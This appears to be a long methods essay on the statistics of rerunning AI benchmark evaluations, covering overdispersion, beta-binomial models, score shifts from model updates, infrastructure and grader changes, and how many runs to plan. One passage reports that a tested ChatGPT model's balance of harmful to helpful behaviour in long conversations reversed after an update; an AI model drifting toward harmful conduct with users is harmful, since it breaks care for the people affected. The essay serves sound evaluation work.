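Many reruns use most of the original questions but not all, so they fall between the two cases. For example, OpenAI's results for o3 and o4-mini covered 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If the missing 23 were a random selection, the difference in true average between the two sets would have a variance of b(1/477 − 1/500). With the value of b implied by Wang's figures, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.4 points, which barely affects the interval.

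However, problems that fail for technical reasons may not be a random selection. If a model scored 70% on the 477 problems and would have solved none of the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%. Rerunning only the 477 problems avoids this uncertainty, provided the developer has published the list.

### Runs that vary more than independent trials

Both formulas assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. If something affects many questions at once, such as a fault in a tool they all need, whole-run scores vary more than the formulas predict. Statisticians call this overdispersion. Adding questions doesn't average out the extra variation, because the same fault affects the new questions too.

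The 23 runs of LiveMCPBench described earlier had a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points, which gives a 95% prediction interval of about 58% to 81% for one further run. If the 95 tasks were independent and all had the same success rate, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points. A set of 23 runs would then show a standard deviation of 5.4 points or more about 15% of the time, so the observed spread is not clearly larger than binomial variation would produce.

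But independent tasks could produce a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points, and only if every task were equally difficult. If differences between tasks account for half of the variance, the expected standard deviation falls to 3.3 points, and fewer than one in 5,000 sets of 23 runs would have a standard deviation as high as 5.4. The excess becomes statistically significant at the 5% level (one-sided) once the between-task share exceeds about 15%. The lowest share Zhou reported for any of the 14 models was 59%, though on a very different benchmark. LiveMCPBench is therefore probably overdispersed, but confirming it would require each task's success rate, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* does not report.

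The grader writes new criteria for each task in every run, so an identical attempt can pass in one run and fail in another. This raises the within-question variance and helps explain why the scores vary so much. If the grader writes each task's criteria independently, though, these differences can't push the standard deviation above 4.7 points, because each task still ends in an independent success or failure. A larger spread requires a cause that affects many tasks in the same run, such as an outage or a change in the grading model that makes it stricter on every task.

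The audit does not separate the agent's variation from the grader's. According to the audit, this would require grading the same saved attempts repeatedly, with fixed criteria and with new ones. A tester with those results could also grade each attempt several times and average the verdicts, which would reduce the grader's share of w without running the agent again.

Overdispersion also affects how to estimate a same-question interval. An interval based on w is more precise when the questions are independent, but it leaves out the effect of any cause that acts on a whole run. An interval based on s includes such effects if the causes varied among the original runs. On LiveMCPBench, assuming that differences between tasks account for half of the variance, the interval for a new run would be ±6.7 points based on w and ±11.4 based on s. A tester who has both kinds of data can compare s² with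 w/q. If s² is clearly larger, the interval based on s is safer.

### Beta-binomial models of repeated attempts

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek (2026) observe that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. They start from a Rasch model, which, like NIST's regression, predicts the success rate from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. They then replace the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, which allows the success rate to vary around the predicted value. The previous section used the beta-binomial differently, to express uncertainty about a fixed success rate.

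A single parameter, κ, controls how much it varies. In the usual form of the distribution, the variance of the number of successes in n attempts is

np(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1))

where p is the predicted success rate for that task. A very large κ gives the ordinary binomial variance. With κ = 9 and five attempts, the variance is 1.4 times as large.

Buran and Čadek fitted the model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and to Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The beta-binomial version fitted markedly better on both. The methods ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, so their intervals around each score were too narrow.

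*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, also found that the beta-binomial version of its Rasch model predicted held-out results better than the binomial version, by about seven standard errors. Letting vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they distinguish strong systems from weak ones did not improve the predictions further.

If a beta-binomial distribution fits well, repeated attempts at a task agree more often than the model of ability and difficulty predicts. This has two possible causes, with opposite effects on a rerun of the same questions. Suppose the model predicts a 60% success rate on a task and an agent succeeds five times out of five. The agent may be unusually good at that task, in which case it will succeed again and the score will be more predictable than the binomial distribution implies. Or a temporary condition, such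 as a tool that was working well that day, may have helped all five attempts. The rerun may then go very differently, so the interval needs to be wider.

A tester can't distinguish these explanations from attempts made at the same time. Zhou sent all five attempts at each problem in a single batch job and acknowledges that the checks could not detect drift over time or a constant link between the attempts. The estimate of w may therefore be too small for predicting a rerun on another day. If a tester spreads the attempts over several days, a lasting strength will appear every day, while a temporary condition will make the results differ more between days than within them.

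## How updates to the model widen the interval

Spreading the original runs over several days can reveal temporary conditions on the service, but it can't show how a later version of the model will score, because all of those runs test one version. If the developer changes the model next month, future runs will have a different true average. Repeating the old test beforehand measures the old version's average and how much its runs vary, but not how far the average will move.

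### Adding the update variance

The standard formula assumes that both evaluations have the same true average, μ. Suppose instead that the true average is μ in the original and μ + δ in the rerun, where δ is the shift that the update causes. The gap between the results then consists of δ and the two run errors. If δ averages zero over the updates that might happen, has variance τ² and is independent of the run errors, the variance of the gap is

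s²(1/n + 1/m) + τ²

The half-width of the 95% prediction interval is 1.96 times the square root of this, treating s and τ as known. More runs shrink only the first term. The table gives half-widths in points for s = 1.5, which is typical of the coding agents described earlier.

| Runs in each evaluation | No update (τ = 0) | τ = 1 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
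| 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

With τ = 3, increasing the number of runs on each side from 5 to 50 narrows the half-width only from 6.2 to 5.9 points. The standard formula gives half-widths of 1.9 and 0.6 points, so its coverage after an update gets worse with more runs, falling from 45% of reruns to 15%.

Blackwell and colleagues' formula has no term for model updates, although they warn that providers may change the underlying hardware and software without notice. Such a term is unnecessary when the model is certain to be the same. It should be included from the start when the rerun uses a newer version, as in AISI's second test of Claude Mythos Preview.

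### The parallel with meta-analysis

Medical statisticians met this problem when they combined trials of one treatment from different hospitals. In a random-effects meta-analysis, each trial has its own true effect, and these effects scatter around an overall average with a variance that is also written τ². The confidence interval for the average narrows as trials accumulate. The prediction interval for a new trial keeps a minimum width, because the new hospital will differ from the average too. Its usual form is

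average ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the overall average and t commonly has k − 2 degrees of freedom for k trials. Versions of a model correspond to the trials, and runs correspond to the patients. Enrolling more patients in each hospital makes every trial more precise but leaves the differences between hospitals as they were.

A meta-analyst predicts from an average over many trials, but a reader of a published score usually has a result from only one version of the model. If the true scores of versions vary independently around a stable level with variance ω², the difference between any two of them has variance 2ω², because both deviate from that level. An evaluator who estimates ω² by fitting a meta-analysis to several versions should therefore double it before using it as τ² in the formula above.

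### Estimating τ from several versions

The raw material is a list of shifts, d, between versions that someone tested with the same questions and procedure. Run noise makes these shifts larger than the true ones on average, so its variance has to come off:

τ² ≈ average of d² − average of s²(1/n + 1/m)

Suppose an evaluator ran four successive versions five times each, with s = 1.5, and got means of 62.0, 65.1, 63.4 and 67.0. The shifts are +3.1, −1.7 and +3.6, and their average square is 8.5. Run noise contributes 2.25 × (1/5 + 1/5) = 0.9. Subtracting it leaves 7.6, and the square root gives a τ of about 2.8 points. If the same means had come from single runs, run noise would account for 4.5 of the 8.5, and τ would be 2.0. When the subtraction gives a negative number, evaluators usually set τ to zero, but this means only that the runs were too noisy to show a shift.

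The evaluator can skip the subtraction if the next comparison will have the same number of runs, since the observed shifts already include the right amount of noise. The half-width is then the root-mean-square shift (the square root of the average square, here 2.9 points) times the t value with degrees of freedom equal to the number of shifts. With three shifts, t is 3.18 and the half-width is 9.3 points. Using 1.96 instead would give 5.7 points, which is too narrow because three shifts give only a rough estimate of τ.

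If a provider may be changing a model without changing its name, the same method works with dates in place of versions. The dates should be about as far apart as the original evaluation and the rerun, because shifts in the score can accumulate. If each update shifts the score independently, the variance from four updates is 4τ².

### How far scores have moved

In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured five version changes, each from an older to a newer version of a model from the same company. Twelve models each marked the same 977 Brazilian school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

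| Version change | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Run noise is much smaller than these shifts. Sunkavalli reports a variance of 1,877 between repeated marks for the same essay by the same model. If the noise is independent across essays, averaging over 977 essays with three marks each gives the difference between two evaluations a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The standard prediction interval for a repeat evaluation would be about ±2.2 points, and the smallest of the five shifts is more than eight times that margin.

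The root-mean-square shift is 90 points, so τ is also about 90. With five shifts, t is 2.57 and the prediction interval after another such update is ±232 points, nearly half the scale. These updates were named releases that users could choose between, so they probably changed the model more than a silent update would. Sunkavalli also points out that each comparison includes any change in the software that served the model.

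*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four families of small open models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It used five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per benchmark and three prompt templates. The 40 shifts between neighbouring generations averaged 8.0 points in size, compared with 2.2 in a simulation where only the sampling changed. The root-mean-square shift in the published scores is 11.0 points, and subtracting the simulated noise gives a τ of about 10.6.

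This estimate is a limited guide to other evaluations. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and answers were limited to 64 tokens. A new generation also involves far more change than a routine update. But the audit does show how shifts accumulate. The root-mean-square shift between the first and third generations was 14.0 points. It would have been 15.5 if the shifts were independent and 11.0 if versions scattered around a fixed level, so the result for these families is closer to what accumulating shifts would produce.

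Tracking a commercial model over time is closer to what happens when someone reruns a test on a model whose name hasn't changed. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly asked four GPT models over 18 months to predict a material's bandgap, which governs how it conducts electricity, from its chemical formula. Each model's error differed from its own average by as much as 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

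These figures can't be converted into τ, because they are maxima and still include run noise, but they do show that change can be sudden. Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change in the service on 20 November 2024, which altered GPT-4o's error within a day. A tester who had made fifty runs earlier that week would have calculated a very narrow interval that was useless after the change.

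Updates sometimes change a model's behaviour more than its score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

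### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. With 1,000 questions, run noise could explain a gap of about four points at most. Kaplan notes that the same study measured how often a version changed its answer when asked again, and the rates were only 2.8% and 7.0%.

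Critics objected that the drop showed a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. The breakdown of the answers supports them on this task. In June, GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on a half-prime set regardless of whether the model can identify primes. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

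This objection matters little for a prediction interval, which concerns the score that a given procedure will produce, and that score fell by 33 points. The objection does affect what someone may conclude when a rerun falls outside the interval. A rerun that scored 51% would have been good evidence that the model's behaviour had changed, but poor evidence that it had become worse at mathematics.

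The study also shows that τ depends on the prompt. Without the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 fell 8.6 points, from 59.6% to 51.0%, compared with 32.9 points with the instruction. GPT-3.5 rose 9.9 points without it and 26.6 points with it. Another project that monitored ChatGPT, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%.

### Why τ doesn't carry over between tests

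Settings can matter as much as prompts. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and increased the harmful share in stages. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the share grew. An evaluator who estimated τ with reasoning on would have put it near zero, which would be far too low with reasoning off. In a preliminary test, Kaplan also found that the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, even though the scores for two of them clearly did.

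The length of the benchmark matters too. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points, and Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8. Cacioli classified 21% of the questions as reliably changed between the Llama models and 28% between the Qwen models, and performance got worse on almost as many of these questions as it improved on.

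That classification counts too many questions of medium difficulty as changed. It uses one threshold for all questions, and for the Llama pair a difference of two correct answers in ten exceeds it. A question whose chance of success stayed at 50% would show a difference of at least that size about half the time. Chance is less likely to explain differences of at least four answers in ten, which occurred on about 15% of all questions for Llama and 24% for Qwen.

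Large gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancel out over 2,000 questions but not over 100. On Cacioli's figures, the change in success rate on a randomly chosen question has a standard deviation of roughly 25 points for Llama and 40 for Qwen. For a sample of 100 questions from the same pool, the choice of questions alone would give the change in score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen, larger than the average gains. For all 2,000 questions, the standard deviations are about 0.6 and 0.9 points. An evaluator who takes τ from a long benchmark and applies it to a short one will therefore get an interval that is too narrow.

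### Objections to a single τ

Developers release updates to improve models, so updates may tend to raise scores. If past shifts have an average of a and a standard deviation of τ, the interval should be centred on the original score plus a. If run noise is negligible or the same in the past and next comparisons, the half-width is t · τ · √(1 + 1/k), where k is the number of past shifts, t has k − 1 degrees of freedom, and τ includes any run noise. In the Yi family, the ten shifts average +7.3 points with a standard deviation of 7.0, so an interval centred on the old score would extend too far below it and not far enough above.

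The evidence that updates generally raise scores is fairly weak. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, 47.5% of the shifts were downward, and the average shift was only +2.3 points. The Claude Sonnet graders became more generous in one update and much harsher in the next. Neither stricter nor more lenient grading is obviously better, and a developer may not even track it. The same may be true of many safety and behaviour tests. An upward correction is easier to defend for a benchmark on which developers openly compete.

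The objection that updates aren't draws from one distribution is harder to answer. Mistral's scores moved by 3.7 points on average between generations and Qwen's by 11.3, so a single τ for both would be too large for Mistral and too small for Qwen. Within the audit, half of the 40 shifts were smaller than 5.7 points, but the largest was 34.7, and four shifts account for 62% of the sum of squares. A normal distribution with the same spread would put about 2 of the 40 outside the 95% limits, but 4 fell outside. The change in GPT-4o's materials predictions was similarly uneven, coming in a single jump. The formula may therefore give intervals that are wider than necessary after most updates and still too narrow after the few large ones.

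An evaluator can reduce this problem by estimating τ only from similar changes, such as minor updates to the same model family. This leaves fewer shifts, and having few shifts is already the main practical difficulty. With five shifts, as in Sunkavalli's study, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate, or from 56 to 221 points. The multiplier t is 4.3 with two shifts and 12.7 with one. Testing more benchmarks doesn't fully solve this shortage, because shifts from the same update may be related. The ten Yi shifts, for example, come from only two updates.

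For these reasons, an estimate of τ is best treated as a rough allowance. Including it is still better than omitting the term, which amounts to assuming that τ is zero.

### Alternatives to estimating τ

With too few past versions to estimate τ, a tester can state a range of shifts and show what follows from it. Suppose the tester is willing to assume that an update moved the score by no more than D points in either direction. In the worst case the shift is exactly D, and nearly all misses then fall on one side, so a half-width of

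D + 1.645 · s · √(1/n + 1/m)

gives at least 95% coverage, provided D is not small compared with the run noise. With D = 3 and s = 1.5, this is 4.6 points for five runs on each side and 3.5 for fifty. The result depends on the choice of D, but readers can see that choice and substitute their own.

The same calculation can be reversed to find how much a model update must have shifted the score to account for a gap. If the original and the rerun each had five runs and differ by 5 points, chance alone could plausibly account for 1.9 points. The update must then have shifted the score by at least 3.1 points for the gap to fall within the standard interval. Readers who know what the developer changed can judge whether a shift of that size is believable.

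Where possible, it is better to use a fixed snapshot, which keeps the weights the same, so τ needs to cover only changes in the surrounding service. But snapshots can become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the study's Portuguese essays and a second set in English, when the provider classed the model as legacy.

Open weights avoid that risk, because anyone can keep a copy. Venugopal and colleagues suggest them for work that needs long-term stability, despite the higher computing costs. The tester still has to record the exact revision, the numerical format and the chat template. Open weights also can't be used to check a closed commercial model's score, which is often the one in dispute.

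While both versions are still available, a tester can measure the shift by running them on the same items. Comparing the versions item by item removes the effect of differences in item difficulty, so a small set may be enough. In Sunkavalli's simulations, re-marking 20 essays under both versions detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays.

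### When something other than the model has changed

A rerun can fall outside the interval even when the weights are identical. In Blackwell and colleagues' comparison of two providers, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.833 over 90 runs through Microsoft's service and 0.840 over 90 through OpenAI's, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The prediction interval for the second average is just over ±0.5 points, so the gap of 0.7 points falls outside it. The two services use different message formats, which may explain the gap. One service was also tested before the other, so something may have changed between the dates. With only one run on the second service, the interval would have been about ±3.7 points, and a gap of 0.7 would have fallen within it.

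For agents, the computer they work on can have a larger effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The tests used the same model, tasks and surrounding software under six different limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than when each task was strictly held to its recommended resources.

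This is partly because strict limits shut down an agent's workspace whenever it briefly exceeded its memory. These and similar faults affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest setting and 0.5% with no limits. But removing faults barely changed the score up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while faults fell by only 1.6. The extra memory made the task easier by allowing approaches that were previously impossible, such as installing large software libraries.

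Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because heavy traffic slows the service, but they did not measure this.

The benchmark's tasks can change as well. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. When they tested 19 agents on both versions, individual scores moved by up to 12 points. Most of the improvement on the repaired tasks came from five where the test program had rejected valid solutions. No fixed correction converts an old score into a new one, because the effect varied between agents. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend, while the scores of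 the two weakest agents fell.

Twelve of the 28 tasks had broken since their release because they depended on software packages, websites or other outside services that had changed. A tester who downloads the same version of the benchmark months later can therefore get a different test, even though no one has edited it. Time limits are another hidden setting. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between two programs for running GPT-5.4 as an agent, and the gap closed when they extended the time limit to 32 times its normal length.

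If a model does the grading, an update to the grader can look like a change in the model under test. Someone who graded one set of essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good set with Sonnet 4.6 would see a spurious 133-point drop in scores.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of GPT-3.5 Turbo (Blackwell and colleagues) | Model version, questions, temperature, seed | 0.7 points |
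| Memory for SWE-bench (Anthropic) | Problems | 1.5 points |
| Resource limits for Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Anthropic) | Model, tasks, surrounding software | 6 points |
| Repairs to Terminal-Bench tasks (Buchanan and colleagues) | Agents | up to 12 points |
| Version of the grading model (Sunkavalli) | Essays, marking instructions | 2 to 13% of the scale |

Several of these effects are as large as the τ of 3 points in the opening example. To find out why a new score falls outside the interval, a tester has to change one thing at a time. The most useful check is to rerun the old snapshot in the new setup. If it reproduces the original score, the model probably caused the miss, but if it misses too, the setup is the likelier cause. Regrading saved answers tests the grader separately, and running a known correct solution shows whether a task still works.

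### The GPT-4o effect that came back

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) shows how easily a miss can lead to the wrong explanation. In the experiment, an agent tried different styles of answer, GPT-4o judged them, and the agent used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how far preferences learned on text tasks carried over to image tasks, on a scale where zero means no carry-over and anything above 0.5 counts as strong.

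In May 2026, eight repeats gave an average of 1.18, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight more repeats with the same protocol and snapshot name all gave exactly zero. The May results have a standard deviation of 0.38, so the prediction interval for the average of eight new repeats runs from 0.73 to 1.63, and the June average is far below it. Liu concluded that a silent update to GPT-4o was "the only plausible explanation".

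Both batches had gone through api2d, a reseller that passes requests on to OpenAI. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment again through another service, DMXAPI, under the same snapshot name, and the effect returned. Five repeats of the original design averaged 1.25, well inside the interval of 0.66 to 1.69 calculated from the May results for five repeats. A lasting change to the snapshot would have affected both services, so this result is strong evidence against one. The paper still presents the silent update as its main finding. It also describes the DMXAPI test in one place as a completed replication on the official API, but says elsewhere that nobody attempted an official replication.

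A fault in the first route during June would explain the results more simply. The reseller might have sent the requests to a different model, or the judge's replies might not have arrived in a usable form. Eight exact zeros are suspicious in an experiment with so much randomness, but one would expect them if failed calls left the agent's preferences at their starting values. In a separate test, GPT-4o as judge produced zero preference and zero accuracy, and Liu excluded that result as a data artefact.

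The published figures don't prove this explanation. OpenAI could have changed the model and then reversed the change before 27 June, and Liu does not report testing the first route again on that day. Sending the same requests through both routes within the same hour, and reading the judge's raw replies, would have shown whether the route was faulty or the model had changed.

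## When a wide interval calls for a fresh evaluation

Someone who only wants to check a published score can accept a wide interval and report that the rerun proves little. Someone who has to act on the score may do better to measure it again. The argument for a fresh evaluation has three premises:

1. A decision depends on the score.
2. The interval contains scores that would lead to different decisions.
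3. New trials cost less than a wrong decision.

Each premise needs some correction. The first applies only if the decision is still open. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025) point out in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* that a replication can only improve decisions that nobody has made yet. For example, a developer can use a new result while it can still delay a release, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

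The second premise could refer to either the confidence interval or the prediction interval. A decision usually depends on the model's true average, so the confidence interval is the one to compare with the threshold. The prediction interval also includes the noise of the rerun and may cross the threshold for that reason alone.

The third premise compares the wrong quantities. New trials waste money if they have almost no chance of changing the decision, even if they are cheap and a wrong decision would be very expensive.

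### Finding the cause of the width

Suppose a model solved a task in 600 of 2,000 attempts, or 30%. The confidence interval is ±2 points, but the prediction interval for a rerun of ten attempts is about ±28 points. Almost all of that width comes from the rerun having only ten attempts. The original result is sound, so the sensible options are to run more attempts or skip the rerun.

When the original is small, a larger rerun helps only up to a point. For the half-width to be at most h, the earlier formula for success rates requires

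1/n + 1/m ≤ h² / (1.96² p(1 − p))

Adding trials to the rerun shrinks only the 1/m term, so even with an unlimited rerun, n must be at least 1.96² p(1 − p)/h². For a success rate of 30% and a target of ±10 points, this minimum is 80.7, so an original evaluation with 80 or fewer independent trials is too small to predict a rerun of any size to within 10 points. If the original and the rerun are the same size, each needs 162 trials.

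| Trials in the original | Trials the rerun needs for ±10 points |
|---|---|
| 80 or fewer | no number is enough |
| 81 | about 20,000 |
| 100 | 418 |
| 200 | 136 |
| 500 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 88 |

The original evaluation needs at least 97 trials to predict a rerun to within ±10 points at a success rate of 50%, and at least 323 to predict one to within ±5 points at 30%. Claude Mythos Preview made ten attempts at "The Last Ones" in April, too few to predict any rerun to better than about ±28 points.

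On a benchmark with many questions, the remedy for a wide interval depends on whether most of the variance lies within or between questions. If the aim is to predict scores on new questions and most of the variance is between questions, the evaluator should add questions. On Zhou's programming benchmark, a second attempt at each problem is worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. The exact number of attempts matters little. Five attempts per problem is the best design at one particular ratio of problem cost to attempt cost. If the actual ratio is ten times higher, the interval is only 1.3% wider than under the best design for that ratio, and if it is ten times lower, the interval is 9% wider.

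If updates to the model account for most of the interval's width, testing the old version on more questions or running it more times won't narrow the interval much, so the evaluator has to test the current version.

### Replacing the old estimate

People often follow a small original evaluation with a large new one, then ask whether it "reproduced" the published score. Suppose the original had 3 successes in 10 attempts and the new evaluation has 24 in 200, or 12%. The normal approximation gives a prediction interval from 1% to 59%, so the new result falls well inside it. Leek and colleagues warned that an imprecise original produces an interval wide enough to include very different results. Calling this a successful reproduction would lend support to the 30% figure, but the new evaluation alone gives a success rate of 12%, give or take 4.5 points, and that estimate should replace the original.

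An evaluator could instead pool all the trials, which gives 27 successes in 210, or 12.9%. Pooling makes little difference here because there are few old trials. It helps more when the two evaluations are of similar size, since doubling the number of trials narrows the confidence interval by 29%. Luh and Guo (2024), in *A Framework for Planning Sample Sizes Regarding Prediction Intervals of the Normal*, recommend merging the original and the first replication into a new "original study" and using it to plan later replications.

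Their method assumes that both samples come from the same distribution, so both runs of a model evaluation must use the same model version, questions, settings and grader. Pooling also requires that nobody chose the original result because of its score. If the original was the best of five runs, a new run alone would be unbiased, but averaging the two would only halve the inflation calculated earlier, from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.58.

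The decision to collect more data must not depend on the score unless the analysis accounts for that dependence, so the evaluator should fix the total amount in advance.

### Why pooling after an update misleads

Suppose the old version of a model solves a task 30% of the time and the new version 60% of the time. If each makes 100 attempts and the results match these rates, the pooled rate is 45%, with a confidence interval from 38% to 52%. The interval is narrow but contains neither version's true rate, because it estimates the success rate of an equal mix of the two versions, and nobody will use that mix.

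A rerun that falls inside the prediction interval is not enough to justify pooling the two results. Claude Mythos Preview had 3 successes in 10 in April and 6 in 10 in May. These results were compatible, but pooling them into a 45% success rate would mix two checkpoints that may well differ.

An evaluator who has an estimate of the update variance, τ², can give the old result a reduced weight. If updates raise and lower scores equally often, the best weight for the old mean, as an estimate of the new version's true average, is

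(s²/m) / (s²/m + s²/n + τ²)

With five runs on each side and s = 1.5 points, the old mean gets half the weight if there was no update, 24% if τ = 1, and 4.5% if τ = 3. When the weight is that small, it is simpler to leave the old mean out, especially as τ is usually a rough estimate.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

An evaluator designing a fresh evaluation can also plan for the next person who will try to reproduce it. The difficulty is that the width of the future prediction interval depends on s, which is unknown until the runs are complete. If the evaluator plans as though s will equal the true standard deviation, σ, the interval will come out wider than intended about half the time. Luh and Guo therefore ask for a number of runs that keeps the interval within the target with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The condition is

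t² · σ² · (c/(n − 1)) · (1/n + 1/m) ≤ h²

where σ is a planning value, perhaps from earlier evaluations. The number c comes from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which describes how much an estimated variance varies from sample to sample. A variable with that distribution falls below c 80% of the time.

*Tempered Expectations* gives the example of a survey of 50 students' sleep, with a standard deviation of 2.2 hours and a planned replication of 70 students. The prediction interval was ±0.82 hours. If the original survey were repeated with 50 students, the interval would be no wider than that only 53% of the time. Raising this to 80% would require surveying 63 students instead of 50.

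The next table applies the condition to a coding agent with σ = 1.5 points and a target of ±2 points.

| Runs in the planned rerun (m) | Runs the original needs (n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
| 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 8 |

For a rerun of five runs, nine original runs would be enough if s were certain to equal σ. The other four allow for the possibility that s is larger than σ by chance.

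A developer can't know how many runs an outsider will be able to do. Luh and Guo also offer a relative target, which compares the interval's width with the width it would have if the original were unlimited in size and the rerun stayed the same. They suggest a ratio between 1 and 2. A larger rerun then requires a larger original, because the comparison interval is narrower. At a ratio of about 1.59, the original survey needs 48 students for a replication of 50, and 78 for a replication of 90.

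### Small telescopes

Many published claims concern a difference, such as one model's lead over another. For these, Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) offers another way to judge a replication and choose its size. Simonsohn sets the standard at the effect that would have given the original study only a 33% chance of a significant result. If the replication shows that the true effect is smaller than this, there may still be an effect, but the original study was too small to provide good evidence for it.

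If an estimate is normally distributed, a true effect of 1.52 standard errors has a 33% chance of reaching significance. Suppose a developer reports that model B beats model A by 2 points, based on five runs of each model and a known standard deviation of 1.5 points per run. The standard error of the gap is 0.95 points, so the lead is just significant, and a true gap of 1.44 points would have a 33% chance of reaching significance. An outsider then runs each model 13 times and finds a gap of 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.59 points.

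The outsider's gap of 0.2 points falls within the prediction interval of −0.2 to 4.2 points, so the two results are compatible. But the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true gap, from the new runs alone, is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.59, or about 1.2 points, which is below 1.44. The published lead could have been an honest result of chance, and the original result still offers little support for a real lead.

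The outsider made 13 runs because Simonsohn's rule of thumb is to use 2.5 times the original sample. If the true effect is zero, this gives about an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below the standard. In *The 90x75x50 heuristic* (2016), he suggests using 3.5 times the original sample for a chance of nearly 90%. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes a version of the analysis that builds the confidence intervals by resampling the data.

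A tester who chooses the number of runs by assuming the published effect is correct will make too few if that effect is inflated. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, calls this approach deeply misleading because published effects tend to be too large. With s = 1.5, detecting a 4-point lead 80% of the time takes about 2 runs per model, but detecting a 2-point lead as often takes 9.

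Shrinking the published effect doesn't fully solve the problem. A project to replicate 21 social science experiments planned for 90% power to detect an effect three quarters as large as the original and, if that attempt failed, a second attempt to detect half the original effect. Simonsohn calculated the sample sizes this rule would recommend for replicating a study with 50 people per group and a 50% chance of detecting its true effect. The average was 133 per group, close to the 125 from the rule of thumb, but the standard deviation was 50, solely because of noise in the original estimate. When the original finding was false, the two attempts together would use about 12 times as many people per group as the original.

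The 2.5 rule is based on the effect size the original evaluation could have detected, which may be quite different from the size that matters for a decision. If a buyer would switch models for a lead of half a point, 13 runs are too few, however small the original evaluation was.

### What new trials are worth

Suppose an AI system succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack. The company that plans to release it can buy a safeguard for $1 million. The company expects to lose $4 million times the system's true success rate without the safeguard, and nothing with it. The safeguard is therefore worth buying if the true rate is above 25%. Each new attempt costs $500.

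With the Jeffreys prior, the expected success rate after 3 successes in 10 is 3.5/11, or 31.8%. The expected loss without the safeguard is $1.27 million, which is more than its $1 million price, so on present evidence the company should buy it. But there is a 34% chance that the true rate is below 25%, which would make the purchase a mistake. If the company knew the true rate exactly, it would skip the safeguard in those cases and save the difference between the price and the expected loss. Averaged over all the plausible rates, this saving is about $99,000. Decision theorists call this average the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most any evaluation could be worth to the company.

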